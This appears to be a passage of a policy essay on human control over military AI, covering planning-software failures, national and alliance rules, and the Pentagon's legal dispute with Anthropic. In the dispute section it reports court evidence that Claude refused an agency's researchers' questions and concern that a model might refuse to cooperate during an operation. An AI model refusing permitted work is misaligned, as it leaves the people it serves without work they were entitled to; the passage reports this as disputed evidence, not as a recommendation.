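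Comparing the planner with and without its stopping conditions would be more informative. Researchers could give dispatchers a simulated night of casualties with several false or missing reports, then measure how long patients waited and how many wrong flights took off. They would also need to vary the number of casualties, because a safeguard that works with five patients an hour may fail with fifty.

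### Whether anyone is left in control

Spreading control over nine cells lets everyone blame someone else when a patient dies. The surgeon can say the rule was sound, the engineer that the system met the requirement, and the dispatcher that the procedure was followed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The tracing condition strengthens this objection because it requires one person who can answer for the system, and there may be no such person if control emerges from everybody's work.

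Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that military command already lacked a single decision-maker long before AI, and that armed forces, lawyers and ethicists have spent centuries developing ways to hold people accountable despite this. Hepworth and colleagues make the related point that "control" already conflicts with delegation between people, since subordinate commanders need freedom to act. Heijnen and colleagues add that those who develop a method have to disclose its limits, and those who choose to apply it are accountable for the consequences.

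The reply is right about history, but people in a chain of command can correct some of its faults as they work. A medic who receives an order that makes no sense can call the officer who gave it. The planning software left guarded patients until last for weeks, and nobody received a call questioning it. Software therefore needs more explicit arrangements than a human staff does.

A first step would be to name a person for every cell. Someone also needs authority over the whole planner, including the power to stop it and the right to be told of every change. Heijnen and colleagues want the reviews led by people with an overview of the system in its actual surroundings. The division's chief surgeon could fill this role. He would have to know how the planner behaves when reports fail, and accept that he will answer for its use. If he does both, many people can share control without breaking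 the tracing condition.

The surgeon's job will get harder as the division connects more software. Boardman and McNeish leave two problems largely open: how to reassess control quickly during an operation, and how to keep it when several AI systems interact. For example, the planner might send patients to the hospital with the most blood while another program sends blood to the hospital with the most patients. Both programs could pass their tests and stay within their limits, but a hospital that got a few extra patients would then get more blood, and therefore more patients, until its wards were full. The surgeon could prevent this with a cap on patients per hospital, but only if he knew that the two programs were using each other's output.

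## What states and alliances require

The division's chief surgeon can be accountable for the evacuation-planning software only if someone assigns him that responsibility, and no treaty requires an army to do so. Some rules on human control cover software for planning, supply and medicine, but nearly all are policies that a defence ministry or an alliance has set for itself and can rewrite. The rules backed by detailed procedures mostly cover weapons.

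The table lists the main instruments. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that began in the Netherlands in 2023.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers | What people must be able to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Senior Pentagon officials review some weapons before development and again before fielding |
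| US AI ethical principles (2020) | The Pentagon | All its AI | Use judgement and care, and switch off a system that misbehaves | The Pentagon |
| UK directive JSP 936 (2024) | The Ministry of Defence | All its AI | Exercise human control by clearly defined means | Senior officers responsible for AI within the ministry |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Allies, politically | All AI for defence | Take responsibility, notice unintended behaviour and disengage the system | Each ally |
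| US-led political declaration (2023) | States that endorse it, politically | All military AI | Understand a system well enough to judge when to use it | Each state |
| REAIM documents (2023, 2024, 2026) | States that endorse them, politically | All military AI | Remain responsible and accountable | Each state |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Nobody, because they are recommendations | AI in the military domain | Nothing specific | Nobody |
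| China's position papers | Nobody, because they are diplomatic statements | Mainly weapons | Keep weapons under human control | Nobody outside China |

### American rules for weapons and for everything else

Directive 3000.09 is the best-known American rule on human control, but it expressly excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't apply to the tool that downgraded secret reports over Iran, to Transportation Command's forecasts or to a robot that searches a tunnel for survivors.

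Even for weapons, the directive lets the Pentagon decide what level of human judgement is "appropriate" and doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgement before launch by choosing where and when a weapon may operate. Officials have sometimes described a stricter rule. DiNapoli quotes a colonel working on defence against small drones, who told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Three years later the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, though the directive's phrase about human judgement hadn't changed. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon in effect already applies meaningful human control to targeting, but in a disjointed way.

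The Pentagon's ethical principles apply much more broadly, to its AI both in combat and outside it. Since February 2020 they have called for that AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliability includes testing a system for each use the department has defined for it. The division that sent too much blood to one hospital would have fallen short of this principle, because nobody had tested the forecast on days when reports were missing. But the principles set no minimum for the amount of testing or the time a reviewer must have.

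In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy. According to Military Times, it calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows and operational concepts around what AI can now do. This covers staff work as well as weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the strategy's instruction to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department buys AI services. Unlike the directive, this clause applies to planning and supply software, but it protects the department's freedom to use the software and doesn't specify what the person using it must know or be able to do.

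Military Times treated both the directive and the strategy as current in September 2026, and there is no sign that either has lapsed since. The standing of the ethical principles in December 2026 is less certain. One section of the strategy is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which suggests impatience with earlier work on responsible AI. But the instruction that the court quotes from that section changes contract terms and doesn't withdraw the principles. They may still be official policy but carry little weight in practice. An officer who cited them to refuse an untested forecast couldn't be sure her superiors would support her.

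### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon is in a dispute over the "any lawful use" clause with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on its use. The company gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

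The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders answer for a war, and that a supplier that forbids lawful uses takes over part of their decision. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later said its leaders had stated in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. This bears directly on human control, because a staff that has to call a company during an operation loses time and may lose the power to act.

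Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what its models could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told an appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

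The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled the first designation unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misapplied a statute about sabotage by an adversary. It also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract.

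On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the government didn't have to show hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The court found it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The California court read similar evidence differently, finding that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found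 that Amodei had confirmed he had no objection to the military use that one of his executives had questioned.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. The California injunction still blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

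On the record before the California court, the two remaining limits would not have stopped anyone from planning an airlift or forecasting demand for blood. But Michael described the company's terms as broader in a November television interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saying they ruled out "battlefield management applications". If so, the dispute would cover the kind of software the Air Force tested in Las Vegas. His account is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Anthropic had insisted on only two limits, and he may have meant earlier or commercial terms.

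A supplier's terms are a weak form of human control. The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. The terms also didn't change the conditions in which officers work, so the captain with two minutes to choose a fuel route would have been no better off under Anthropic's contract than under the Pentagon's. Training is different because a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse them whatever the contract allows. This prior control by the developer could prevent a grave mistake or leave a commander without a tool she had planned around.

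The Pentagon's preferred clause leaves the limits to the law and the department's own policies, so it protects people only as well as those do. The law of war regulates attacks in some detail but barely covers what a logistics officer must understand before approving a forecast.

### Britain, NATO and China

In a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed AI-enabled weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The statement also set ethical principles for all of the ministry's AI, not only its weapons, and one of them requires clear human responsibility and defined means of human control.

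JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns those principles into instructions. The ministry published the first part in November 2024. The directive applies to AI across defence, including back-office software, and requires teams to assess ethical risks and manage them for as long as a system is in use. If the division with the evacuation planner were British, JSP 936 would give its chief surgeon good grounds to insist on a named owner, a risk assessment and a new test after a major update. Its weakness is that the ministry checks its own compliance. A patient's family couldn't use the directive to force a test, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether anyone had done one.

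In October 2021, allied defence ministers adopted NATO's first AI strategy, which sets out six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest of these to human control, calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each ally applies the principles separately, so officers in the same multinational headquarters could have governments that interpret "appropriate" differently. NATO also set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice, but the board can't stop a national army from using a program.

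In a December 2021 position paper on military applications of AI, China used the strongest term, calling on states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human "control." That may rule out little, judging by a paper China submitted to the UN weapons talks in 2018. It described the autonomous weapons of concern as lethal, acting without human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A weapon that can be switched off doesn't fit that description. Neither paper offers a test for the "human-machine teaming software" that the Chinese army has been trying to buy. China may have stricter internal rules for its staffs, but its public position doesn't reveal them.

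### Summits, a declaration and UN votes

Of the international texts, the 2023 political declaration is the most explicit about AI that isn't a weapon. The United States launched it at the first REAIM summit and published the final version that November. Its description of military AI includes decision-support systems, the fusion of intelligence data, and software for payroll and promotions. According to the declaration, people who use such systems or approve their use should be trained well enough to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This would cover the captain with the fuel trucks, who didn't know what went into the risk score on her screen. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. It provides for no inspections or penalties, so a state could endorse it without training anyone.

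The REAIM summits have lost support over time:

- In The Hague in February 2023, about sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", which called for appropriate human involvement in military AI. The United States joined, but China did not.
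- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles. Both the United States and China declined.

Signatures are a poor measure of what armies do. Some of the 35 signatories may never act on the principles, and the United States has domestic rules whether or not it signs. But the two leading military AI powers both accepted a modest text in 2023, and they no longer jointly support a similar new one.

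The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Few other international texts single out these areas, which the talks on autonomous weapons leave out. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution. A year later, the United States also opposed UN resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association.

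States have put more effort into regulating autonomous weapons than military AI that doesn't use force, but they still have no binding rules for these weapons. A week-long UN conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a weakened pledge to hold further discussions on new rules within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Around 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Given this disagreement, states are unlikely to agree soon on a treaty covering software for tasks such as convoy planning.

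### Control, judgement and involvement

The blood program shows why the choice between these words matters. The logistics officer had ten minutes, saw a recommended split with no sign that reports were missing, and approved it.

A rule requiring human *judgement* could count this as compliance because he looked at the figures and formed a view, even though that view was worth little when the program had supplied nearly everything he knew. Melissa Johnson, an official at US Special Operations Command, said that AI is "not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it" (National Herald, *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*). That aim is reasonable, but a recommendation can largely determine what an officer concludes even if he is free to judge. But requiring "judgement" also lets a commander do the thinking beforehand, which suits software that disconnects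 infected computers faster than anyone can follow.

*Involvement* is even easier to satisfy, because the developer, the tester and the officer all took part. Its advantage is that it draws attention to people who worked on the system long before that night. An inquiry into whether the tester's involvement was appropriate would soon find that she got three days instead of the two weeks she requested.

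*Control* is the only one of the three that requires someone to be able to change the result. The officer had the authority to alter the split but no information that would have given him a reason to, so his control was nominal. The commander had more control a month earlier, when she could have kept the reserve. But a government can read "control" narrowly, as the power to switch a system off, and in that sense the officer had it throughout.

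The adjectives in these policies matter as much as the nouns. The American, British and NATO texts use "appropriate", which lets whoever applies the rule set the threshold. "Meaningful" at least rules out a token approval, although states have never agreed on how much more it requires. An instruction to show officers the age of every report and give them time to query it would have helped the logistics officer more than any change to the noun.

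### Whether an approval button shows control

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She told members that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, and questioned whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop the harm.

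The hearing was mostly about targeting, but her point holds for any approval. A click records that somebody accepted an output, but not what that person had read or whether they could realistically have refused. Mysyshyn wanted tests to use realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system and investigators can trace its decisions. An army could run such tests on a supply program as easily as on a targeting one. Military Times reports no measurements from the witnesses of how often officers approve bad recommendations, so the testimony helps show why an approval doesn't prove control but is weaker evidence of how often control is missing.

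Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested deciding which systems need attention based less on how autonomous they are and more on whether they rely on statistical inference, how they fail in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit them. These criteria would cover much of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, such as casualty forecasting tools, which don't control weapons or vehicles but can fail badly when the data change. They would also cover spam filters, so the test would need a further condition about how much harm an error could do.

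Outsiders currently have little chance of learning whether AI contributed to a mistake. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators said US forces had probably fired it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon still has not released its findings. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the department's annual reports on civilian casualties include information about AI. This would give outsiders some of the missing information about attacks, but the reports would not cover the four patients who died for lack of blood.

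### Flexible wording or binding rules

Supporters of flexible wording can point out that tasks differ widely. A law that gave every reviewer five minutes would allow ample time for an award citation and too little for a blood forecast, and it would delay a defence against a computer worm until it was too late. The word "appropriate" lets an army set a different threshold for each task and change it when the software changes. Flexible texts also attract more states than binding ones. Commanders have their own reasons for caution, too. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has warned that troops must be "very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told National Herald that commanders want to avoid unintended effects such as friendly fire because they want their missions to succeed.

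Commanders have the strongest incentive to prevent mistakes that hurt their own mission. That incentive gives less protection to a wounded prisoner who waits 50 minutes longer for a helicopter, because the delay does not affect the mission. The people who decide how much human control is "appropriate" are also often the people who want the work done faster. Policies are easier to undo than laws, since a new defence secretary can replace a policy with a memo, without a vote of the legislature. These are good reasons for binding rules, and the existing legal duty to review new weapons probably does not cover most planning software.

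But a binding rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. American law requires the Pentagon to run a centre that studies how to reduce civilian harm. In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported problems with the wider programme, including that staff had been lost or reassigned, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior committee had stopped meeting. A treaty would be harder to enforce, because foreign inspectors can't use satellites to check how long a staff officer looked at a screen, as they can to count missile silos.

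A legislature could make certain procedures compulsory but leave the thresholds to commanders. It could require an army to name a person responsible for each consequential system, test the system under the conditions in which staff will use it, and keep the records an inquiry would need. Commanders would still decide how many minutes a reviewer gets, but they would have to record that number and their reasons for it. Much of this material would be secret, so inspectors and legislators with security clearances would have to check it. They would need the power to examine the program itself as well as the log of who approved each action.
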